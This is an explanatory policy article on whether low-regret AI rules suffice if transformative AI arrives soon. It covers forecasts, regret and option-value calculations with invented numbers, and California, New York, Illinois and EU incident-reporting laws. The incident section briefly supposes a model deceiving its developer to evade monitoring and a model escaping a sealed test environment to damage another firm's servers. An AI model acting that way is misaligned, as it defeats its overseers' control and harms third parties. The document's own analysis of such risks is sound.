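# Are low-regret AI policies enough if transformative AI arrives within a few years?

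## Low-regret AI policies and what short timelines demand of them

Low-regret AI policies are measures that have few drawbacks and do some good whether very powerful artificial intelligence arrives next year or in thirty years. Common examples are requiring AI developers to publish how they handle risk and to report serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and increasing the number of people outside the companies who can test the systems. Much of the appeal of these policies is that a legislature can pass them without first agreeing on when powerful AI will arrive.

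People disagree about whether low-regret AI policies are enough if transformative AI arrives soon. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and "short timelines" refers to the view that it is likely within about five years. If that view is right, a government that starts with low-regret policies may have very little time to add anything to them.

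### What "regret" means

Regret here means how much worse a policy turns out than the best available policy would have in the circumstances that actually arose. Suppose a family living beside a river signs up for flood warnings by text message and moves their papers upstairs, which takes an hour. If the river stays low, their regret is that hour. If it rises by a metre, they save the papers but lose the ground floor, and their regret is the value of the ground floor minus the cost of a flood barrier.

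Policy writers call a measure "no-regret" when it is worth having in every future they take seriously, and "low-regret" when it might go to waste but the waste would be small. Both labels describe the decision to add a measure and don't imply that the measure is enough. A family can be right to sign up for flood alerts by text and still deeply regret having no other protection when a big flood comes.

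A second term, "adequate", describes a policy that brings a stated risk below a stated level in time. The text alerts were low-regret but inadequate against a metre of water.

### Clark's "no regret" list

Much of this argument appeared in March 2025 in a short essay by Jack Clark, in *Import AI 405*, an issue of his newsletter. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He wrote that he had so far pushed for things that help on both short and long timelines, and gave four examples:

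- an ecosystem of third parties who measure and evaluate AI systems
- more government monitoring of the economy, to make AI-driven changes visible
- investment in chip manufacturing, electricity generation and the like
- deeper investment in the security of the leading AI developers

He called these minimal "no regret" actions because they would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He was reluctant to go further because he did not want to make policy bets that pay off only if timelines are short. But he was also increasingly worried that powerful systems might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and he thought his list would "almost certainly not" be enough in that case.

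Clark then named some actions that he thought someone who believes in very short timelines might want, but would probably regret if the timing were wrong. One was security at AI companies so tight that it makes staff miserable. It slows their work, and frustrated companies might later abandon it. Another was a legal requirement for third-party testing of models before release, which adds friction and invites a backlash like the one against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024. He also considered publicising specific misuses of AI to get policymakers' attention. If the misuses didn't happen, policymakers would be harder to warn the next time, and the publicity might inspire someone to attempt them. He recommended none of these outright and asked for a wider conversation.

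Security and outside testing appear among both Clark's low-regret actions and his more demanding ones. The two versions differ in how extensive the measures are and whether they are mandatory, so "low-regret" describes the degree of a policy as much as its kind. Clark's list also goes beyond safeguards to other things a country would be glad to have, such as chips and power stations. These don't protect anyone from a dangerous model, and building more of them could well bring such a model sooner.

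### The usual package

Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are missing from Clark's examples, though both are standard in later proposals. The low-regret package, as advocates of modest AI rules now usually put it together, has four main parts:

- Transparency rules make developers publish their safety policies and some account of their testing, so that outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it does.
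- Incident reporting makes developers tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong. A failure at one company can then warn the others, and officials can notice a pattern that no single company would see.
- Whistleblower protection shields employees from retaliation when they disclose a danger. It is there for cases in which the published documents are incomplete or false.
- Testing capacity means the staff, computing power and access that outsiders need to examine a system themselves, without relying on the developer's word.

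All four produce information. None of them, taken alone, stops anyone from training or releasing a model.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly separated investments that are robust across scenarios from strategies that make sense only under a particular timeline. (Large language models did most of the drafting, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They classed technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking capability trends, and forums for international coordination as robust, and aggressive near-term safety requirements as timeline-dependent.

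Sarma and colleagues also warned that many of these "robust" preparations may not mature in time under the shortest credible timelines. An evaluation institute that takes four years to staff is of little use if the dangerous system arrives in two. They concluded that governments should begin at once and put first whatever they can carry out quickly. That is sensible advice, but it means that a measure is useful on every timeline only if somebody can finish it on the shortest one.

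### How far the forecasts diverge

Whether Clark's condition holds is a question on which forecasters differ by more than twenty years, partly because they are forecasting different events.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, long used a milestone it calls the automated coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave dates for the milestone from two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) turned to two later milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, good enough that a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is an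 AI that can automate all white-collar work.

The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI) under a much stricter definition. The system must be on sale and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panelists forecast when more than half of them would agree that such a system exists.

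On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, between 1,800 and 1,900 people have answered each of two AGI questions. The "weakly general" question resolves when a single system meets a fixed list of criteria, or when its developers credibly state that it can. For the stronger question, Longterm Wiki lists passing a hard Turing test, assembling a complicated model car, and scoring high on tests of knowledge and coding.

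| Forecaster | Event | Central estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | |
| Metaculus, late October 2026 | First weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
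| Metaculus, late October 2026 | First general AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 | 2039 to 2065 (middle half, experts) |

The 2050 figure is easy to misread because it is conditional on AGI arriving this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the figure implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. The panel also answered a question closer to the definition of transformative AI. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank at least as high as agriculture as a force in human history. People who cite this panel as evidence that there is plenty of time tend to omit that estimate.

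The short forecasts are themselves conditional. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. The November dates also assume no substantial slowdown.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did much to move those dates. Anthropic had given METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier,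 the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

The model's next prediction deserves some caution, because the model was just this far off and the group said it had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors. Other short-timeline forecasts from the same week add less support than they seem to. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) within a year, but she was extrapolating from the same METR findings.

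Ramez Naam argues the reverse in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reads data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI as showing that the systems manage far shorter tasks in messy real work than the famous charts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. Naam uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released the same detail, while METR looked only at Anthropic, so both may be roughly right about the companies they examined.

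Forecasters' track records give some reason to plan for shorter timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already posted a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. The panel's underestimate of coding progress weakens the case for planning around 2050, though it doesn't show that the panel is wrong about every white-collar occupation.

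In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He concludes that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. The low-regret package was designed with later dates in mind and copes with them fairly well, but it may assume more time than 2027 allows.

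### Three tests of adequacy

Whether a policy is adequate depends on the deadline it has to meet, and the arrival of a given AI system may be the wrong deadline. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until some capability exists from the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things go. A policy has to take effect before that point, which could come before the public notices anything or well after. With that deadline, there are three questions to ask of any package of policies.

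Better security at a developer reduces harm directly, since it makes the model harder to steal. Disclosure rules might too, if a company behaves more carefully when it knows that outsiders will read the results or that its own engineers can safely complain. Nobody has shown convincingly how large this effect is for frontier AI.

The METR assessment gives mixed evidence on whether outside assessments can inform decision-makers in time. It moved serious forecasts by a year or more within days. But Anthropic took part by choice and kept the right to redact, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating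 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Officials therefore have little means of verifying METR's conclusion. The frequency of assessments matters too. Sarma and colleagues judge that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and AI capabilities on some measures now double within months.

Low-regret policies can produce trained testers, reporting channels and agreed legal definitions that a stricter regime could use. But a binding restriction, meaning a legal rule that can stop or limit the training, internal use or release of a model, also needs somebody with the power to impose it in time. That requires either standing authority, which is granted in law before anyone needs it, or a legislature that can act very fast. Experience so far gives little reason to expect that speed from a legislature. AI systems have passed professional examinations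 and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, and Sarma and colleagues observe that policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones.

The tests carry unequal weight, because a package that directly reduced harm enough could pass on that alone. Otherwise, it has to both inform people and leave them able to act. A warning protects nobody if the official who receives it has no power to respond, and officials are unlikely to use their powers without evidence.

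Different answers lead to four positions. Some hold that the package suffices, because they expect change to be slow enough, or the direct effects large enough, for ordinary law to handle the rest. Others see it as a foundation that gives governments the knowledge and institutions to do more when the evidence warrants it. Some advocates of this approach call it radical optionality. A third group wants licensing now, which would require developers to get official approval before training, using or releasing a powerful model. A fourth group wants a halt now. Lifland and colleagues, for example, call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

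## How to weigh doing too little against doing too much

A government choosing among disclosure rules, standing authority, licensing and a halt can do too little or too much. If it does too little, a dangerous system may arrive that officials have good reports about but no means of stopping. If it does too much, it gives up benefits, money and public goodwill to prevent something that was still decades away. Measuring regret lets it compare these mistakes on one scale.

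### The regret formula

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, set out the usual definition. They study the planning of infrastructure such as electricity networks, where an investment lasts for decades and nobody can say how likely each future is. In symbols, a policy's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss available in the same world:

```
R(a, w) = L(a, w) − min{ L(b, w) : b is an available policy }
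```

Here *a* is the chosen policy, *w* is the world that comes about, *L* is the loss and *R* is the regret. Regret is zero if the government chose the best policy for that world, and it can't be negative. The subtraction removes any harm that no policy could have changed. If an AI disaster would be equally bad under every available policy, every policy has zero regret in that world.

A government can use either of two common rules to choose a policy from these figures. To minimise expected loss, it multiplies each policy's loss in each world by the probability of that world, adds up the results for each policy and chooses the policy with the lowest total. To minimise maximum regret ("minimax regret"), it finds each policy's largest regret in any world and chooses the policy for which that figure is smallest. Minimax regret appeals to public planners because it needs no probabilities. Britain's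 National Grid uses it, under the name "least worst regret", to choose each year which network reinforcements to start.

Minimising expected regret ranks policies in the same order as minimising expected loss. A policy's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss available in the same world. That lowest loss is the same whichever policy is chosen, so subtracting it lowers every policy's expected loss by the same amount.

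### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. It compares three policies under short timelines and under long ones.

| Policy | Loss, short timelines | Loss, long timelines | Regret, short | Regret, long | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-regret package alone | 100 | 1 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Package plus standing authority to halt | 60 | 3 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Strict licensing now | 40 | 15 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

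The 3 for standing authority might cover the cost of keeping a capable office and the chance that it halts something harmless. The 15 for licensing covers delayed products and small firms that give up. If timelines are short, licensing still leaves a loss of 40, because officials make mistakes and some developers are out of their reach.

If *p* is the probability of short timelines, the expected losses are:

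- package alone: 100*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 99*p*
- package plus standing authority: 60*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 57*p*
- licensing: 40*p* + 15(1 − *p*) = 15 + 25*p*

The package alone has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 4.8%. Standing authority is best between 4.8% and 37.5%, and licensing is best above that. So a government would have to be more than 95% sure of long timelines to prefer the package alone. Current forecasts fall on both sides of the 37.5% threshold for licensing.

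The thresholds are easier to see as odds. A stricter policy is worth adopting when the odds of short timelines, *p*/(1 − *p*), are greater than the loss it adds in the long-timeline world divided by the loss it prevents in the short-timeline world. Standing authority adds 2 and prevents 40, so it is worth adopting at odds above 2 to 40, or a probability above 4.8%. Moving from standing authority to licensing adds another 12 and prevents another 20, so the threshold for licensing is odds of 12 to 20, or a probability of 37.5%.

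All of this assumes that officials use their authority in time. If we assume they usually don't, and raise the loss from standing authority with short timelines from 60 to 95, standing authority is never the best choice. The package is best when *p* is below 18.9%, and licensing is best above that. Standing authority does better than the package only when *p* is above 28.6%, where licensing is better than both.

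Two people who both put the chance of short timelines at 25% should therefore favour different policies if they disagree about officials. The one who trusts officials to act promptly should favour standing authority, while the one who expects them to hesitate should favour licensing now, even though she thinks less of the government.

### Choosing without probabilities

Minimax regret favors licensing, because its largest regret is 14, compared with 20 for standing authority and 60 for the package. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so it would still favor licensing if the chance of short timelines were one in a million. It can sometimes lead to the right policy, but that seems to be luck.

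Planners who use minimax regret usually answer that nobody can defend a particular probability. Anderson and Zachary accept this but think the rule mostly shifts the difficulty to choosing scenarios, because the result depends heavily on which few the planner includes. They also show that including a policy nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others.

Suppose, in the invented table, that a lobby group proposes to repeal the disclosure rules and subsidise AI developers instead. This leaves the country 10 better off with long timelines (a loss of −10) but produces a loss of 200 with short ones. The proposal's largest regret is 160, so a government following the rule would reject it. But it lowers the best available loss in the long-timeline world from 1 to −10, which adds 11 to the regret of every other policy there. Licensing's largest regret rises from 14 to 25, while standing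 authority's stays at 20. The government now prefers standing authority to licensing, only because of a proposal it rejected. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for public projects could exploit this.

They also prove that the flaw is hard to avoid. If a rule uses only regrets, responds smoothly to them and never changes its ranking of two options because of a third, it is equivalent to minimising expected loss under some set of probabilities. Minimax regret is still a reasonable way to find where a policy is most exposed, but a government that wants consistent choices will also need probabilities, even rough ones.

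### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

In the table, the government decides once, but real governments can decide again when they know more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) give a theory of how much it is worth to be able to decide later. Their standard case is a piece of wild land, which a developer can leave alone this year and still build on next year, but can't get back after building.

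The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives an example with a forest. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. In the OECD's version, clearing the forest at once is worth more on average than committing to keep it, but suppose for simplicity that clearing it at once is worth only 150 and that the two outcomes are equally likely. A planner who has to settle the forest's future today would keep it, for an average of 190. A planner who can wait to learn what the forest contains would keep it if it holds something valuable and clear it if it doesn't, for an average of 230. The difference of 40 is the option value, which is the value of deciding after learning instead of before.

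Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the general form as the expected value of the best choice minus the best expected value:

```
option value = E[max(keep, develop)] − max(E[keep], E[develop])
```

The value of learning the outcome before deciding is never negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. Fisher adds that the option to postpone has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting, and this condition matters a good deal for AI.

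The theory of irreversible decisions can favour either waiting to adopt strict AI rules or adopting them at once, depending on what is hard to undo. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, separates two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". Money spent on complying with a policy cannot be recovered if the policy proves unnecessary, which is a reason to wait. Environmental damage may also be permanent, which is a reason to act.

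Pindyck's numerical example shows how closely acting now and waiting can balance. A policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of a pollutant. Each ton now causes $20 of harm a year, and in ten years that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting the policy now, for a net gain of $0.5 billion. But when Pindyck includes the option of waiting ten years to learn the true harm, waiting is better by $87 million. When he also slows the pollutant's decay from 2% a year to 1%, so that the damage lasts longer, acting now is better by $162 million.

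Greater uncertainty favours waiting in this model. If the future harm per ton is either zero or $40, the average is unchanged and the worst case is worse, yet the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million. This advantage comes from the money the government saves by not having acted if the pollutant proves harmless. If it proves harmful, the government can adopt the policy then, and the policy will still work.

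That last assumption is the most likely to fail for AI. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall the copies. A government that waits until after a point of no return has no effective policy left to adopt. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that in environmental models the irreversible cost of policy often has a larger effect than irreversible damage. He re-examines that result for a case with an avoidable tipping point. AI policy with short timelines looks more like the tipping-point case than the case of a slowly accumulating pollutant, though how much more is uncertain.

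Waiting also helps only if it produces useful information soon enough. A year of testing might reveal a lot about whether current systems can build their successors, but much less about whether a system more capable than humans would accept correction, if no such system exists to test.

Society can't simply rely on companies to wait on its behalf, even though they learn the most from building the systems. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a developer that learns whether a technology is harmful while developing it. In one version, the developer bears only part of the harm if the technology is unsafe, so it has less reason to stop than the public does.

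Irreversibility alone can't settle the matter, because doing too little and doing too much can both cause irreversible losses. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because nobody gets the time back. If licensing delays an AI-developed medical treatment by two years, the patients it would have saved in that time are a permanent loss too. More usefully, Sunstein suggests that regulators facing an uncertain and irreversible loss should be willing to give something up to keep their flexibility.

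Standing authority is one such option. In the invented table, it adds a loss of 2 if timelines are long and prevents a loss of 40 if the danger comes early and officials respond in time. But not every power to act later is a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms should adopt AI, repeats an older warning that an option needs a credible right, a limited downside and a meaningful later decision about whether to use it. A power to halt doesn't meet the last requirement if no minister would dare to use it.

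The example shows roughly how reliable the authority has to be. If a timely halt leaves a loss of 60 and a late one leaves a loss of 100, the figure of 95 used above corresponds to a one-in-eight chance that officials act in time. Standing authority is the best policy for at least some forecasts as long as that chance is above roughly 21%. The time earlier disclosure rules took to lead to binding ones is therefore relevant to whether standing authority is worth having.

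### How far to trust the numbers

The losses in the worked example are made up, and their ratios determine the answer. Multiplying every loss by ten would leave the thresholds unchanged, so nobody has to know the absolute size of the harm. Changing the ratios, however, can move the thresholds a lot. Suppose that, relative to the package alone, standing authority prevented a loss of 20 instead of 40 if timelines were short, and added a loss of 4 instead of 2 if they were long. The package alone would then be preferable up to a 16.7% chance of short timelines, not 4.8%.

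Climate economists can compare policies using established models. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, combined six climate models with seven discount rates, the rates at which a planner marks down future costs. They compared 43 policies, including doing nothing, across the resulting 42 scenarios. The policy with the smallest maximum regret kept warming below 2°C under most of the cost and damage assumptions they tried. AI policy has no comparable set of models that specialists accept, so a similar calculation would look more rigorous than it was.

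Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends testing each strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails, without first agreeing on a forecast. In the small example, that would mean asking how late officials can be before standing authority stops being worthwhile. That seems easier to answer than how many points of loss to assign to a disaster.

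Very large losses can also make the forecasts hardly matter. If the loss with short timelines includes human extinction, and that column alone is 1,000 times larger, licensing has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of short timelines is above about 0.06%. The same reasoning would justify almost any restriction against almost any imaginable catastrophe.

The regret formula offers some protection here because it counts the difference a policy makes, not the size of the disaster. Multiplying the column by 1,000 assumes that licensing would prevent 60% of an enormous loss, just as it prevented 60% of a moderate one. Someone who thinks licensing would lower the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point should enter that much smaller benefit. Doing too much may also lead to enormous losses, for instance if a government used emergency powers over AI to entrench itself.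 Extinction is still a serious consideration, but an advocate of strict rules has to show that the rules would work and can't rely only on how bad the outcome would be.

Stronger measures might not work. Mengesha notes that regulators want to hold developers accountable without driving innovation offshore. If licensing moves the most advanced work to a country with weaker safeguards, it could make the short-timeline world worse than the low-regret package alone would. Suppose licensing leaves a loss of 40 when it works and 110 when it backfires. Unless it works at least 71% of the time, its average loss is above the 60 that standing authority leaves, so it isn't the best choice however likely short timelines are. Standing authority can fail too. Mengesha observes that, for safety triggers in general, false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed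 alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

### Sunset clauses

Legislators can reduce the regret of strict rules by adding a sunset clause, which ends a law on a stated date unless the legislature renews it. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier describes several versions. The simplest lets the law lapse whatever happens, which he thinks often suits emergencies. Others set a trial period, a review against stated criteria and a vote on renewal. Frazier, who worries more about rules that outlive their purpose than about rules that come too late, argues that an end date can make legislators and the public more willing to support bold measures.

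In the invented example, much of the loss from licensing under long timelines comes from years when it stays in force although nothing dangerous is near. Suppose a three-year sunset clause cuts that loss from 15 to 6 and leaves the loss under short timelines at 40. Licensing is then better than standing authority if the chance of short timelines is above 13%, instead of above 37.5%.

Pindyck also finds that the case for acting now is stronger when more of a policy's cost can be recovered. If the government can recover 90% of the cost of his pollution policy by reversing it after ten years, adopting it now is worth $98 million more than waiting. But if the government can recover less than 62.5%, the right to reverse the policy has no value. An AI developer that moved abroad because of licensing may not return when licensing ends, so a sunset clause may not recover the cost of losing it.

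The end date can also fall too early. If there is a one-in-four chance that licensing lapses just before the danger arrives, with the same loss of 100 as under the package, licensing's average loss with short timelines rises from 40 to 55. The point at which it becomes better than standing authority then goes back up to 37.5%, which erases the sunset clause's whole advantage over standing authority. A three-year law is a poor fit for someone who thinks transformative AI is most likely in year four, unless renewal is close to certain.

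Frazier acknowledges the opposite failure, in which a temporary law becomes permanent. Legislators may win over opponents by promising an honest review, but the political mood may then change, or the review may leave out critical information. Past reviews of American regulations give some idea of how much the quality of such reviews varies. Between 2001 and 2006, nine federal agencies examined more than 1,300 regulations and changed very few of them. A study of reviews by 22 agencies, completed by 2014, found that they revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time.

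A vague sunset clause also makes companies unsure whether the law will last. Pindyck expects firms to postpone some compliance spending if they think the government may reverse a policy. In his model, this delay helps because it saves money. But if an AI law is meant to protect against a danger in the next few years, the postponed spending might be the security work the law was supposed to bring about.

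Frazier also proposes sunrise clauses, which keep a law from taking effect until the regulator has shown it can enforce the law. He cites California's privacy agency, which fell so far behind its deadlines for writing rules that a court delayed the rules. A sunrise clause would spare companies from arbitrary enforcement by an unprepared agency. But if transformative AI arrives within a few years, licensing could start too late, and opponents of the law could delay it further by keeping the agency short of money and staff.

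## What the transparency and reporting laws require

Three American states have put much of the low-regret package into law. California was first, enacting SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that she signed amendments to it in March 2026. Illinois had enacted SB 315 by July 2026. The European Union's AI Act, which dates from 2024, lets officials take a model off the market, a power that none of the states has created.

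### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue was above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds.

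A smaller company that trains such a model must still publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so. A company that matches a frontier model's abilities with less computing power has no duties under these laws. California's legislators acknowledged that such models may become dangerous and that the state might then need another law. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

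The EU's threshold is lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add other models to the category.

The table also includes California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. It lets the state recognise competent AI auditors and puts no duties on developers.

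| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500M revenue | Same | Same | Auditors who seek state recognition | Models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission |
| Developers must publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted yearly audit | Nothing | Summary of training data |
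| Reportable incident | Injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Same | Same | None | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | None | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
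| Largest fine | $1M per violation | $1M, then $3M | $1M, then $3M | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15M, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027 for incident reports, 2028 for frameworks and audits | January 2027; criteria due by January 2028 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Can officials stop a model? | No | No | No | No | Yes, on the EU market |

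California's start date applies to most of SB 53, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). The 2027 date for incident reports in Illinois comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

The central document in the state laws is a "frontier AI framework", which each large developer writes describing its own practices. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model's weights and how it uses outside testers. The laws set no minimum standard for any of these, so a company could comply by accurately describing a weak policy.

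The laws go a little beyond disclosure because they require a company to follow its own framework, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that gives expert help with biological weapons until it has a working filter. If it releases the model without the filter, it has broken the law, and the state attorney general can sue.

The company can also change the promise, and then has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. The text seems to allow it to drop the filter requirement on March 1, release the model on March 2 and publish the change on March 31. It would still have to publish a report summarising its risk assessments on the day of release, but the report can come out with the model, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to read it first.

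Companies may redact trade secrets and any information whose disclosure would endanger security or public safety. They must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the unredacted text for five years. A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

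### Which incidents count

All three states define a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

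A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

Only the fourth event can give officials a warning before serious harm happens. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until it led to harm. The whistleblower part of SB 53 defines the term more broadly, to include stolen weights that lead to property damage, but that definition only helps to determine which employees the law protects.

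Suppose a model under test escapes its sealed environment, breaks into another company's servers and does $2 million of damage without hurting anyone. The developer has to report this only if the model deceived it and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first and has an obvious incentive to decide that the risk was no higher.

The EU's definition is broader because it includes serious harm to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, and has no billion-dollar threshold. The voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Developers that sign it must report within five days if someone copies their models' weights, even if nobody has been hurt.

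### When the deadline starts

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets this to mean that the 15 days start only once an incident has definitely taken place. New York gives a company 72 hours, starting when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief trigger, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its window is also 72 hours.

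The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. Suppose a developer's engineers conclude from logs that an incident probably occurred, but need three weeks to confirm it. New York and Illinois would receive a report by day 3. On Route Fifty's reading, California might not receive one until day 36, and 21 of the extra 33 days would come from waiting for confirmation. Reporting on suspicion will produce some false alarms, but all three states let a company amend its report later.

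A company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company has 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious harm, counting from when it learns that its model was involved.

### What officials receive and what they can do with it

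A state report can be very short. It gives the date, why the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. None of the three laws requires the logs or technical details that an engineer would need to check the account. New York's new oversight office has a form of standing authority, limited to information, that lets it fill this gap without returning to the legislature. It may add reporting requirements, including for information after an incident.

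Officials must review the reports and may pass them to other parts of government. The laws don't require officials to warn other developers, and they exempt the reports from public-records requests. The public gets only an annual summary with the details combined and the names removed, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. So whether other companies learn from one company's failure depends largely on what officials choose to do.

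The findings that introduce California's law describe incident reports as helping the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". New York's legislators copied much of that passage but kept only the reference to monitoring. New York's version describes both laws more accurately, because neither law gives the officials who receive a report any new power to respond to it.

### Whistleblower protection

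California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who disclose a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that the New York act has no such protection.

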